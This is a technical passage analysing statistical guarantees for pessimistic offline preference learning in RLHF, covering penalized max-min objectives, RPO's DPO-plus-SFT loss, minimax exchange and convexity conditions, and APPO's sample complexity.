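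Both methods always answer correctly, and both become more polite as the data accumulate. The exact method is always polite from about 1.2 million pairs, where the penalized method with C₀ = 1 is polite only 62% of the time. The penalized method needs about 22 million pairs to be always polite, or 0.9 million if η is tuned to this comparator, whose C is about 5. So the extra power of C reflects a real loss from fixing the weight, at least in this problem. It also makes the penalized method's dependence on coverage worse than the best possible, which is linear in C by the lower bound that Zhu and colleagues proved for linear rewards. Huang and colleagues face the same trade-off in setting the strength of their chi-squared regularizer.

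### The factor in R

The relaxation is not responsible for the squared exponential in Theorem 5.3. It comes from a lemma in the appendix, which bounds the slope of the sigmoid from below on the interval from −R to R. The slope at z is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). The lemma replaces each of the two factors with its own smallest value, 1/(1 + e^R), and multiplies them. But the factors sum to 1, so one is at its largest when the other is at its smallest. The true minimum slope is

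$$\sigma'(R)=\frac{e^{R}}{(1+e^{R})^2}=\frac1\kappa,$$

which is larger than the lemma's value by a factor of e^R. For R = 1 the theorem has 13.8 where κ is 5.1, and for R = 5 it has about 22,000 where κ is 150. Substituting the true minimum into the proof restores the exact method's factor.

Later work on the same kind of objective supports this. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a model of corrupted labels and a length penalty. Its bound has the same (C² + 1)/√N, and its η does not depend on C either, but its factor in R is 3 + e^R, which is at least κ and exceeds it by less than 1. The bound compares the learned policy only with the policy that has the best KL-regularized value, and it measures the gap in that value instead of in reward alone.

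The loose lemma also affects the algorithm, because its constant appears in η and makes the prescribed weight smaller than it would be with the true slope. In effect, the weight suits a comparator with C = e^R/√3, which is about 1.6 for R = 1 and 86 for R = 5. When the reward range is wide and C is near 1, following the theorem therefore gives much less pessimism than the analysis calls for.

Even with the correct slope, the penalty requires an input that the exact method does not. The exact method's radius ζ depends on the size of the class and δ, but not on the slope of the sigmoid. In the penalty's trade-off, κ and C appear only as a product, so a weight chosen without κ leads to κ² in the bound, just as one chosen without C leads to C². The appendix inadvertently includes an example. Its final η lacks the factor 1/(1 + e^R)² and would give a bound with the fourth power of 1 + e^R, whereas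 the η in the main text yields the stated theorem.

### The KL term

The new term is the comparator's KL divergence from the reference policy, divided by √N. The divergence is a second measure of coverage, and it can be large even when C is small. In the two-feature example, the always-correct policy had C = 0.5 even when it used phrasing absent from the data. If the reference policy never uses that phrasing either, the KL divergence is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee against this comparator. Liu and colleagues restrict their policy class to responses that the reference policy can produce, which excludes such cases, but the divergence can still be large.

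The max-min guarantee holds without the β term, since setting β to zero in the derivation leaves the rest of the bound unchanged. Liu and colleagues include the term because it lets them turn the objective into a single training loss, the DPO loss plus an SFT loss.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, drop the KL term, arguing that it adds unnecessary pessimism. Their policies use rejection sampling, which draws n responses from a base policy and returns the one with the highest reward. They prove a bound with C² + 1 over √N and no KL term, but only against other rejection-sampling policies. They also solve for the reward before the policy, and Liu and colleagues rely on the KL term to show that this order gives the same policy as max-min. Their factor in R is close to κ when R is the full width of the reward range, where it equals (1 + e^{R/2})².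 They write it as (1 + e^R)², the same form as the loose factor, because their rewards run from −R to R.

They also tested whether a pessimistic reward makes KL regularization unnecessary. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train one-billion-parameter models to summarize posts. Another language model compared the summaries with human-written ones.

| Reward used in training | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL from reference policy |
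|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward collapsed, while training on the pessimistic reward did not. But the pessimistic reward without the KL penalty did only 0.6 points better than the ordinary reward with the KL penalty, so the experiment is evidence that pessimism can replace the penalty, but not that it produces a better policy. For a comparator with a divergence of 114, as in the last row, the term in Theorem 5.3 adds 1.14 to the bound at N = 10,000, regardless of the reward range.

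### Slightly worse than the baseline

The exact method never does worse than the baseline policy when the confidence set contains the true reward. For the penalized method, setting C = 0 in the theorem leaves a term of order 1/√N plus the baseline's KL term, so the learned policy can be worse than the baseline by about the sum of these two terms.

A direct argument shows where the shortfall comes from. The baseline's relative value is always zero, so its inner minimum is just the loss of the best fit r̂. The learned policy's inner minimum is at least as high, and evaluating its objective at r* gives, for β = 0,

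$$J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ J(\pi_{\text{base}})-\frac{\ell(\hat r)-\ell(r^*)}{\eta N}.$$

The possible shortfall is the amount by which the best fit to the data exceeds the true reward's fit by chance, divided by ηN. This difference in fit is at most Λ with probability at least 1 − δ, which allows a shortfall of 0.06 in the two-feature example with R = 1, N = 10,000 and C₀ = 1. The possible shortfall is usually much smaller. With two weights to fit, the difference is about 1 on average, which allows a shortfall of 0.005.

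An example with two responses shows how the policy can end up below the baseline. Response a is better than b by 0.01, and the baseline chooses each half the time. By chance, b wins 5,050 of 10,000 comparisons, so the fitted reward is 0.02 higher for b. With a confidence radius of 2, the exact method's set includes rewards under which b is anywhere from 0.02 worse to 0.06 better, so it returns the baseline. The penalized method with η = 0.02 chooses b 75% of the time. Near the baseline, a small change in the policy moves the inner minimization's solution only slightly away from the fitted reward, so even a weak apparent advantage shifts the policy. The resulting policy is only 0.0025 worse than the baseline, but this still violates the strict guarantee.

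The choice of baseline affects how useful the weaker guarantee is. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the responses on one side of the comparisons as the baseline, while Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses. In the two-feature example with weights 0.9 and 0.1, about 71% of preferred responses are correct, compared with 50% of all responses. Being almost as good as the preferred responses can therefore be a stronger guarantee than being at least as good as the data as a whole. Liu and colleagues argue that the data normally cover this baseline, since either response in a pair may be preferred. This argument would fail if one side of the pairs almost always won.

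### A weight that adjusts

Both the extra power of C and the shortfall against the baseline come from using the same η for every policy. They disappear if the outer search chooses η together with the policy. Let ζ = log(2|𝓡|/δ), the radius from the exact proof, and maximize over both π and η

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{V_r(\pi)+\frac{\ell(\hat r)-\ell(r)}{\eta N}\Big\}-\frac{\zeta}{\eta N}.$$

If r* is within ζ of the best fit, this expression is at most V(π) for every η, so maximizing over η cannot overstate a policy's value. Repeating the derivation above then gives a bound that holds for every η at once:

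$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \min_{\eta>0}\Big\{\frac{\eta\,\kappa^2C(\pi)^2}{4}+\frac{3\zeta}{\eta N}\Big\}=C(\pi)\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{3\zeta}{N}}.$$

This is the exact method's bound with the same constant, and it doesn't require knowing C or κ. For the baseline policy, the expression approaches zero as η grows, so the guarantee of doing no worse than the baseline also holds again without an error term.

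The adjustable η acts as the multiplier in a true Lagrangian, which makes the confidence radius an input again. It also requires the likelihood of the best fit and a separate η for each policy the search considers. The fixed weight avoids these requirements, but its user must either accept C² or know which comparator matters and how well the data cover it. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues instead chose η by its performance on held-out data.

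## Does the guarantee carry over to a single training loss?

With a fixed penalty weight, the problem has no constraint, but it still has a minimization over rewards inside a maximization over policies. Liu and colleagues remove this nesting by reversing the order of the two and solving the maximization in closed form. The resulting loss differs from DPO's by a single term. The guarantee carries over if reversing the order leaves the solution unchanged, which depends on the shape of the reward class.

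### From max-min to DPO plus SFT

The penalized objective φ(π, r) is η times the KL-regularized value of a policy π relative to the baseline under a reward r, plus the average log loss of r on the data. Max-min finds the worst reward for each policy and then picks the best policy, whereas min-max finds the best policy for each reward and then picks the worst reward. The derivation first assumes that both orders give φ the same optimal value.

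For a fixed reward, the search over policies is now the ordinary KL-regularized problem, whose solution is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_r(x)},\qquad Z_r(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best regularized reward for a prompt is β log Z_r(x), so only a search over rewards remains:

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb E_x\big[\beta\log Z_r(x)\big]-\eta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r]-\tfrac1N\,\ell(r)\Big\}.$$

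The next step is the one that gives DPO its loss. Solving the formula for π_r for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z_r(x).$$

The normalizer Z_r(x) depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of the reward differences in ℓ. It also cancels between the other two terms. The remaining expression depends on the reward only through π_r, so one can search over policies directly. Up to a constant, the loss is

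$$\mathcal L_{\text{RPO}}(\pi)=\underbrace{\eta\beta\;\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{SFT loss}}+\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi).$$

Liu and colleagues call this regularized preference optimization (RPO). A single network encodes both the worst-case reward and the best policy against it. With the η and β from their Theorem 5.3, the weight on the SFT loss shrinks like 1/N.

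In the three-response example, a beat b in the only comparison, and the DPO loss did not rule out answering c half the time. With the preferred response as the baseline, RPO adds the SFT term −ηβ log π(a), and only the policy that always answers a minimizes the combined loss. More generally, moving probability from c to a and b in proportion to their current probabilities leaves the DPO loss unchanged but lowers the SFT loss for any baseline that never answers c.

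If the two orders give the same policy, the bound for the penalized method also holds for RPO, with the same 1/√N rate and the same dependence on the comparator's coverage.

### When the order matters

Suppose there are two responses, a and b, and the reward class contains only two functions, with values (1, 0) and (0, 1) on (a, b). The data never compare a with b, so both functions fit equally well. The baseline and the reference policy each choose a and b with probability 1/2. For now, β is zero.

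A policy that answers a with probability p has a worst-case reward of min(p, 1 − p). The max-min policy therefore gives each answer with probability 1/2 and has an expected reward of 1/2, whichever reward function is true. Min-max first chooses the reward function under which the best policy scores lowest. Here the best policy gets 1 under either function, so min-max can choose either. If it chooses (1, 0), its policy always answers a and gets 0 when the true reward is (0, 1).

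Reversing the order of the max and min can only raise the optimal value, here from 1/2 to 1. Once the reward is fixed, there is no benefit to hedging against the other reward. A KL penalty alone doesn't help much, since with β = 0.1 the min-max policy still answers a with probability 0.99995.

Adding the average reward (1/2, 1/2) to the class makes min-max give the max-min policy in this example. With β = 0.1, the best regularized value is 0.93 under either original reward and 0.5 under the average, so min-max selects the average. The best policy under the average is the uniform reference policy, which is also the max-min policy.

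The repair also requires the KL term. With β = 0, adding the average reward to the class gives max-min and min-max the same value, but every policy gets 1/2 against that reward, so min-max could still return the policy that always answers a. With any positive β, the reference policy is the only best response to the average reward.

### What the exchange requires

Theorem 5.6 of Liu and colleagues gives conditions under which the min-max policy solves the max-min problem. It relies on Ky Fan's 1953 minimax theorem.

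The reward class must be compact. This holds for a network whose output depends continuously on its weights if the weights stay within a closed and bounded set.

The policy class must contain every policy that uses only responses the reference policy can produce. A network of fixed size cannot represent all of these policies, but this is a minor limitation because it only has to represent the best policy for each reward, which has a formula.

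The demanding condition is that φ be convex-like in the reward. For any two rewards r₁ and r₂ in the class and any α between 0 and 1, the class must contain an r₃ with

$$\phi(\pi,r_3)\ \le\ \alpha\,\phi(\pi,r_1)+(1-\alpha)\,\phi(\pi,r_2)\qquad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

If the class is convex, it contains the weighted average of r₁ and r₂. This average can serve as r₃ because the log loss is convex and the other terms are linear in the reward.

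The convex-like condition is formally weaker than convexity, but the difference is small where pessimism matters most. Suppose r₁ and r₂ both fit the data as well as any reward in the class. Then r₃ cannot fit better, and the inequality must hold for every policy, including those that always give one particular response. Up to a shift for each prompt, r₃ must therefore equal the weighted average on every response the baseline can give and must not exceed it on any other response. So the class must contain a reward very close to the average of any two best fits, even though these may differ widely on responses outside the data.

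The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example above, adding one average was enough, even though a class of three functions isn't convex, because the class then contained the average that min-max would select from all possible averages.

When the two orders have the same value, every max-min policy is a best response to the min-max reward. The KL term makes that best response unique, so it must be the max-min policy, which completes the proof.

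### Related losses with the same condition

Two other groups reached similar losses. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2025) adds α times the best achievable KL-regularized value to the total log loss, where α corresponds to ηN. It fixes each reward's average under a calibration policy at zero, which serves the same purpose as subtracting a baseline. Its SFT-like term amounts to a KL divergence from the calibration policy to the learned policy, the opposite direction from the usual penalty. This divergence becomes infinite if the learned policy assigns zero probability to a response that the calibration policy can give.

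The proof that this is a max-min method also uses convexity in the reward. The sample-size theorem covers only linear rewards, which form a convex class. Even for linear rewards, its constants include the coverage of the learned policy, so it doesn't establish single-policy concentrability. The corollary for RPO is stronger in this respect.

Cen and colleagues also trained Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy declined as DPO training continued but held steady with their loss. This result is encouraging, but their theorem doesn't cover such networks.

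In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) train the policy so that its implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), matches an explicit reward model. Their pessimistic version guards against the worst of a family of plausible reward models by adding a KL term to the loss. Huang and colleagues call all three methods "DPO+SFT" and criticize them on the same grounds.

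### A counterexample with a safe answer

Huang and colleagues prove that DPO plus SFT has no single-policy concentrability guarantee if the reward class can be non-convex. Their construction elaborates the two-reward example. It has two equally likely prompts, four responses and two candidate rewards, r₁ and r₂, which differ only on the second prompt. The reference policy also generates the data and serves as the baseline.

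| Response | Reference probability | Prompt 1, both rewards | Prompt 2, r₁ | Prompt 2, r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 1/2 | ζ₀ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| risky A | 1/(2N) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| risky B | 1/(2N) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| useless | (N − 2)/(2N) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true reward is r₁, and ζ₀ is a small positive number. The comparator always gives the safe answer. Its probability ratio to the data is only 2. Its coverage coefficient C is zero because the two rewards agree on its value relative to the baseline. A method with a single-policy concentrability guarantee should therefore do nearly as well as the comparator.

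The risky answers are so rare that the data may contain neither of them. In that case, r₁ and r₂ fit the data equally well. They also have the same best regularized value, because the reference policy gives both risky answers the same probability. The two rewards therefore tie under min-max. If the tie is broken in favor of r₂, the resulting policy moves toward risky answer B, whose true reward is zero.

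The proof gives a lower bound of 0.06 on the probability of such data. Only comparisons on the second prompt can distinguish the rewards, and counting only those gives a probability of about 0.37 when N is large.

The size of the loss depends on β:

- If β is at most 1/(2 log N), the gap is at least 1/16, however large N is. With N = 10,000 and β = 1/√N = 0.01, as in Theorem 5.3, the policy gives answer B almost every time on the second prompt and the gap is 0.25. The max-min policy's gap on the same data is about 0.0004.
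- If β is larger, the policy stays too close to the reference and gives the safe answer too rarely on the first prompt. With ζ₀ proportional to 1/log N, the gap is at least of order 1/log N. At that rate, halving the gap means squaring the number of pairs.

The proof breaks ties adversarially, but any tie-breaking rule must fail at least half the time for one of the two rewards, because the learner cannot tell which is true. The failure also doesn't require an exact tie. Suppose the data contain a single comparison on the second prompt, between the safe answer and risky answer A. The safe answer wins with probability 38%, and when it does, min-max strictly favors r₂.

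Adding the average of r₁ and r₂ to the class removes the failure in this example too. Under the average, the safe answer and both risky answers have reward 1/2 on the second prompt, so the best policy against it mostly gives the safe answer, which the reference policy favours. The counterexample therefore proves that some condition on the class is necessary, but not that RPO fails on the classes people use. Huang and colleagues also show that their chi-squared method keeps a 1/√N rate on this problem without the average.

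They find the result surprising because an optimistic version of the loss, which subtracts the SFT term and suits online data collection, needs no convexity. It needs none because it maximizes over both rewards and policies, and the order of two maximizations can always be swapped.

### The same reversal in offline reinforcement learning

*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) finds the same problem in offline reinforcement learning with numerical rewards. It distinguishes two kinds of pessimism. Policy-centric pessimism chooses the policy with the best worst case, as max-min does. Value-centric pessimism uses the same order as RPO. It first finds the plausible model of the world in which the best achievable value is lowest, and then acts optimally in that model.

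Methods that estimate Q*, the value of an action followed by optimal behaviour, usually take the value-centric route. They do so because a candidate for Q* gives the value of its own best policy, but generally not that of any other policy.

In the first example, two actions are worth either (1, 0) or (0.49, 0.51). The best achievable value is lower in the second case, so value-centric pessimism uses that case and selects the second action. If the first case is true, that action is worth 0, while the other is worth 1. Policy-centric pessimism selects the first action, which loses at most 0.02.

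That comparison allows only single actions. A randomized policy that mixes the actions equally raises its worst case from 0.49 to 0.50 but loses 0.5 in the first case. Exact max-min would make this poor trade because it optimizes only the worst case.

A second example avoids this complication. Two actions are worth (1, 0) in one case and (0, 1) in the other, and a third is worth 0.99 in both. Max-min always takes the third action, with or without randomization. Value-centric pessimism takes one of the others and can get 0.

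Regularization limits the damage, however. Liu, Snyder and Wei prove that value-centric pessimism does achieve a 1/√N rate, with single-policy coverage and no convexity condition, if the gap is measured in regularized value. For a one-step problem with KL weight β, their bound includes the factor

$$3\Big(1+\frac4\beta\Big)\Big(1+\frac1\beta\Big).$$

This is about 1,350 for β = 0.1 and about 120,000 for β = 0.01. Ignoring logarithms and other constants, the bound exceeds the reward range until N reaches about 1.8 million, even with perfect coverage and β = 0.1. The result is compatible with the counterexample, which measures true reward. A large β makes the regularized problem easier but also keeps the policy close to the reference.

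### Is convexity a mild condition?

Liu and colleagues describe their requirements as "mild regularity conditions", while Huang and colleagues call the convexity requirement unrealistic for language models. Compactness and the unrestricted policy class are mild. The case for convexity rests on two examples, linear rewards and Lipschitz rewards (functions whose slope stays below a fixed limit).

Linear rewards satisfy the condition, and the bound for them is useful. The linear case covers a model that learns only a final linear layer on fixed features, but not one that trains all its weights.

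The set of all bounded Lipschitz functions is also convex, but it is too large for the theorem to give a useful bound. If 𝒩 is the number of functions needed to approximate this set to within ε, then log 𝒩 grows like ε^(−d), where d is the dimension of the space of prompts and responses. Theorem 5.3 uses an ε proportional to 1/N, so log 𝒩 grows like N^d. The bound contains √(log 𝒩/N), which doesn't shrink with N for any d. A sharper analysis might give a bound that does shrink, but very slowly in high dimensions.

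Lipschitz networks of a fixed size don't necessarily form a convex class. The average of two networks with one hidden layer generally has twice the width. In RPO, the rewards come from policies, and the average of the rewards for π₁ and π₂ corresponds to the policy proportional to √(π₁π₂). For the rewards to form a convex class, the language model class would have to contain such a policy for every pair of its members. Averaging two models' token scores doesn't produce this policy, because normalizing each token separately differs from normalizing over complete responses.

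In the limit of a fully flexible network, the policy class can represent every distribution and the reward class is convex, which satisfies the condition. The theorem still does not apply, because it needs a finite R and the rewards are unbounded. Fisch and colleagues show that in this limit, if no response appears in more than one pair, every minimizer of the DPO loss makes the winner of each pair infinitely more likely than the loser, relative to the reference policy, whatever β is. Some minimizers put almost all their probability on responses that never appear in the data.

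The SFT term removes this last problem. If there are no prompts and the baseline is the set of winning responses, the RPO loss has a single minimizer, which gives each of the N winners probability 1/N for every positive η. In this limit, RPO imitates the preferred responses. It avoids overoptimization, but the penalty weight no longer controls the degree of pessimism.

Real networks lie between these extremes. The KL term gives a way to measure how much their lack of convexity can matter. Let G be the amount by which the min-max value exceeds the max-min value, divided by η to put it in units of reward. For any reward r and policy π,

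$$\phi(\pi_r,r)-\phi(\pi,r)=\eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

Let π̂ be the max-min policy and π_RPO the policy that the reversed order returns. Applying the identity to the min-max reward shows that the KL divergence between them is at most G/β. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in probability by the KL divergence, then gives

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{RPO}})\ \le\ R\,\sqrt{\frac{G}{2\beta}}.$$

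So RPO's guarantee is that of the penalized method plus this extra term, which is zero when the two orders have the same value. The term is very sensitive to G when β is small. With R = 1 and β = 0.01, it stays below 0.01 only if G is at most 0.000002. In the counterexample of Huang and colleagues, with N = 10,000 and data that contain neither risky answer, G is about 0.2.

For a neural network, the size of G is unknown. Measuring it would require the exact max-min value, which RPO was designed to avoid computing. RPO outperformed DPO in experiments by Liu and colleagues on models with about seven billion parameters, but the better scores could come from either imitating good responses or a small G.

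## What if the worst-case reward is found only approximately?

RPO avoids the search for a worst-case reward, but it needs a condition on the reward class that neural networks may not satisfy. Methods that keep the max-min order must run this search, and with a neural reward model it usually stops before reaching the minimum.

### Incomplete search errs toward optimism

Let L(π) again be a policy's lowest relative value over the confidence set. Suppose the inner search returns some reward in the set, under which the policy's relative value is L(π) + e(π). The error e(π) cannot be negative, because no reward in the set gives a value below the minimum. (A search that strays outside the set can go lower, but that amounts to using a larger confidence radius.)

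Let π̃ be the policy that maximizes L + e. Its true relative value is at least L(π̃), so for any comparator π

$$J(\pi)-J(\tilde\pi)\ \le\ \big[V(\pi)-L(\pi)\big]+e(\tilde\pi)-e(\pi).$$

The bracketed term is the exact method's bound. Only the error at the returned policy weakens the guarantee. An error at the comparator can only improve it, and errors at policies that the outer search rejects have no effect.

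The outer search tends to select policies for which e is large. In the three-response example, suppose each inner search starts at the best fit (0.8, 0.3, 1) and covers a tenth of the distance to the worst allowed reward. The policy that always answers a then appears to be worth 0.24 relative to the baseline, but its true worst case is 0.15. The policy that always answers c appears to be worth 0.32, but its true worst case is −0.85. The outer search therefore selects c and loses the whole reward range. The inner search would have to cover at least a sixth of the distance for the outer search to select a.

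The guarantee against the baseline also weakens, because the returned policy can be worse than the baseline by up to e(π̃). The baseline adds no error to this bound, since its relative value is zero under every reward.

It is hard to check afterwards whether e(π̃) was small. A longer search at the returned policy may find a worse reward, which proves that the error was large, but a failed search doesn't prove that the error was small unless we also have a lower bound on the minimum. For linear rewards, the inner problem is convex and duality gives such a bound, but no comparable bound is available for neural networks.

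### How accurate must a penalized search be?

When a penalty replaces the constraint, every reward in the class is allowed, so an incomplete search can err only on the optimistic side. The inner objective multiplies the policy's value by η. If the search ends within ε of this objective's minimum, the same argument adds ε/η to the suboptimality gap.

Since η shrinks like 1/√N, this extra term grows like ε√N, so ε must be of order 1/N to keep the 1/√N rate. In the two-feature example with R = 1 and N = 10,000, the weight chosen without knowing C is about 0.019. An inner error of 0.0001 then adds 0.005 to the bound, an error of 0.001 adds 0.05, and an error of 0.01 adds more than half the reward range. For comparison, guessing every label at random gives an average log loss of 0.69.

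If the optimizer's accuracy stays fixed, more data eventually makes the bound worse. The table shows the bound against the always-correct policy.

| N | Exact search | ε = 0.001, same η | ε = 0.001, η reset for ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 |

In the last column, η is larger to allow for the inner error. The bound then levels off instead of rising, but setting η this way requires knowing ε.

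### APPO: a different penalty

Kang and Oh designed adversarial preference-based policy optimization (APPO) to combine a practical search with a sample-size bound. They study control problems in which trajectories have H steps and rewards add up over steps. One policy collects all the data, N labelled and M unlabelled pairs of trajectories, and also serves as the baseline.

They describe the problem as a two-player game in which the policy moves first and the reward responds. The reward player minimizes the policy's relative value plus a penalty for departing from the maximum-likelihood reward r̂:

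$$r_\pi\in\arg\min_{r}\Big\{V_r(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathcal E(r)\Big\},\qquad \mathcal E(r)=\mathbb E_{(\tau,\tau')\sim\text{data}}\big|\Delta_r-\Delta_{\hat r}\big|.$$

Here Δ_r is the difference in reward between the two trajectories of a pair. The weight λ multiplies the fit term, so it corresponds to 1/η. The penalty needs no labels once r̂ is available, which is why unlabelled trajectories are useful.

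The obvious alternative to this penalty is the log loss of r minus that of r̂. Kang and Oh reject it because the game has no multiplier for the likelihood constraint, so the method would not be statistically efficient. They are right about the average log loss with a weight of one. In the two-feature example where politeness might be harmful, setting η = 1 gives a policy that is polite only 50.02% of the time even with unlimited data, while the exact method is always polite once it has enough data. But their objection does not apply to all likelihood penalties, since Liu and colleagues obtain a 1/√N bound by letting η shrink with N.

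The absolute-value penalty works with a weight that does not depend on N. The log loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum, so small departures from the best fit add almost nothing to it, and the worst-case reward always differs slightly from the best fit. An absolute-value penalty grows at the same rate for small departures as for large ones. If that rate exceeds the rate at which a departure can lower the comparator's value, departures no longer reduce the sum of the comparator's value and the penalty.

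### The threshold for λ

The penalty weight λ is large enough when it exceeds K_traj, the largest ratio of a trajectory's probability under the comparator to its probability in the data. An average error of 0.01 on the data can change the comparator's relative value by at most 0.01 × K_traj.

For example, suppose there are two responses, a and b, and a makes up 10% of the data. Response a is better by 1, R is 1, and the class contains every reward function with values between 0 and 1. A policy that always answers a has K_traj = 10. Assume unlimited data, so that r̂ is exactly right. With λ = 2, the max-min policy answers a only 46% of the time, leaving a gap of 0.54 that more data can't reduce. Any λ of at least 5 gives the optimal policy, so the theorem's requirement that λ exceed 10 is stricter than necessary here.

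A very large λ is also a problem because it keeps the worst-case reward close to r̂, and in the limit the method just maximizes the fitted reward. The bound below grows in proportion to λ, so the user needs a value above K_traj but not far above it. Choosing that value requires some knowledge of coverage, which the exact method doesn't need.

### How APPO alternates

Evaluating a new policy under a candidate reward would normally require running it, or simulating it in a model of the environment. Kang and Oh avoid this by searching over value functions instead of rewards. A value function f_h(s, a) predicts the total reward from step h onward after action a in state s. For a given policy, each value function implies a reward, namely f_h(s, a) minus the expected value at the next step. The policy's relative value under that reward equals

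$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{(s_h,a_h)\sim\text{data}}\big[f_h(s_h,\pi)-f_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

where f_h(s, π) averages f_h over the policy's own actions. Every state in this formula comes from the data.

The algorithm first fits r̂ and a model of the dynamics by maximum likelihood and starts from a uniformly random policy. It then repeats two steps for T rounds:

1. Find the value function that minimizes the sum above plus λ times the penalty for its implied reward.
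2. Multiply the probability of each action by the exponential of a small constant times its value, and renormalize.

The output is a mixture that picks one of the T policies at random and follows it throughout.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 4.1 of Kang and Oh sets λ above K_traj but of the same order. Write 𝓕 for the class of value functions, 𝓟 for the class of dynamics models and |A| for the number of actions. In this theorem 𝓡 is the class of rewards for single steps. Let Λ be log(|𝓡|/δ), as before, and let Λ_F and Λ_P be the same logarithm with H|𝓕| and H|𝓟| in place of |𝓡|. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap against the optimal policy is at most of order

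$$K_{\text{traj}}\,\kappa\,\sqrt{H\Lambda/N}\;+\;RH\,\sqrt{\max(HT\Lambda_F,\,\Lambda_P)/M}\;+\;RH\,\sqrt{\log|A|/T}.$$

The three terms come from having too few labels, unlabelled trajectories and rounds. With 25 steps, ten actions and R = 1, the explicit form of the last term falls to a tenth of the reward range after about 72,000 rounds.

The proof splits the gap in each round into three parts. Let π_t be the policy and r_t the worst-case reward in round t. Then

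$$\begin{aligned}J(\pi)-J(\pi_t)=\ &\big[V(\pi)-V_{\hat r}(\pi)\big]\\&+\big[V_{\hat r}(\pi)-V_{r_t}(\pi)+V_{r_t}(\pi_t)-V(\pi_t)\big]\\&+\big[V_{r_t}(\pi)-V_{r_t}(\pi_t)\big].\end{aligned}$$

The first bracket is the fitted reward's error on the comparator. It is at most √K_traj · ρ, where ρ is the fitted reward's root-mean-square error on the data.

The second bracket is where the threshold matters. Because λ exceeds K_traj, the drop from r̂ to r_t in the comparator's value is at most λ𝓔(r_t). And because r_t minimizes the penalized objective up to an error e_t, it does at least as well there as the true reward:

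$$V_{r_t}(\pi_t)+\lambda\,\mathcal E(r_t)\ \le\ V(\pi_t)+\lambda\,\mathcal E(r^*)+e_t.$$

The terms in 𝓔(r_t) cancel, which leaves at most λρ + e_t.

The third bracket compares two policies under the same known reward. In a single round it can be large, but the exponential updates keep its average over the rounds small. Averaging all three brackets gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \big(\sqrt{K_{\text{traj}}}+\lambda\big)\rho+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t+RH\sqrt{\frac{\log|A|}{2T}}.$$

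This form holds for every comparator whose probability ratio is below λ, not just the optimal policy. Inner errors are averaged over rounds, so an occasional bad search does little harm. An error in the fit term 𝓔 adds λ times its size to the bound, so it only has to shrink like 1/√N, rather than 1/N as in the likelihood version.

The strict guarantee against the baseline no longer holds, because when the baseline is the comparator, the first bracket is zero but the terms λρ and e_t remain.

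### What APPO costs compared with the exact method

APPO is fairly compared with Zhan and colleagues' exact method for unknown dynamics, which minimizes over a confidence set of dynamics models as well as one of rewards. To reach a gap of ε, both methods need labelled data of order 1/ε², but the exact method needs unlabelled data of order 1/ε² and APPO needs order 1/ε⁴. Halving the target gap therefore takes four times as many unlabelled trajectories with the exact method and sixteen times as many with APPO.

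The extra power comes from the alternation. The policy in round t depends on all the value functions chosen before it, so there are up to |𝓕|^T possible policies. The sampling error must be small for all of them at once, which makes M proportional to T/ε², and T itself is of order 1/ε². This is a worst-case count, so the true requirement could be lower. However, the published proof omits the factor λ from its bound on the penalty's sampling error. Restoring it multiplies the required M by up to λ² but doesn't change the power of ε.

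The labelled sample sizes for APPO and the exact method match in ε, κ and the size of the reward class, but not in coverage, although Kang and Oh describe them as matching. APPO's requirement grows with K_traj squared, and the exact method's grows with C², which is at most K_traj. If K_traj is 100, the coverage factor is 10,000 for APPO and at most 100 for the exact method. Liu and colleagues' penalty has the same drawback, since the C² in their bound can be as large as K_traj.

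Kang and Oh note that their analysis also works with a coefficient that, like C, is based on reward errors. But that coefficient would have to cover every reward that some value function in 𝓕 implies, and these rewards may lie outside 𝓡. So restricting the reward class, which made C small in the two-feature example, helps APPO only if 𝓕 is similarly restricted.

For language models the dynamics are known, so a simpler version of APPO applies. It searches over rewards directly and runs the current policy to evaluate them. It needs only order 1/ε² unlabelled data, but it generates about 1/ε² new trajectories in each of about 1/ε² rounds, so the 1/ε⁴ scaling is in computation rather than data.

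### What the theorem assumes about optimization

Theorem 4.1 covers finite data and finitely many rounds, but not incomplete minimization. Its proof bounds the part of e_t due to sampling and takes the rest to be zero, because it assumes that the value function in each round is an exact minimizer over the whole class. The class must also contain the value function of every policy under every candidate reward.

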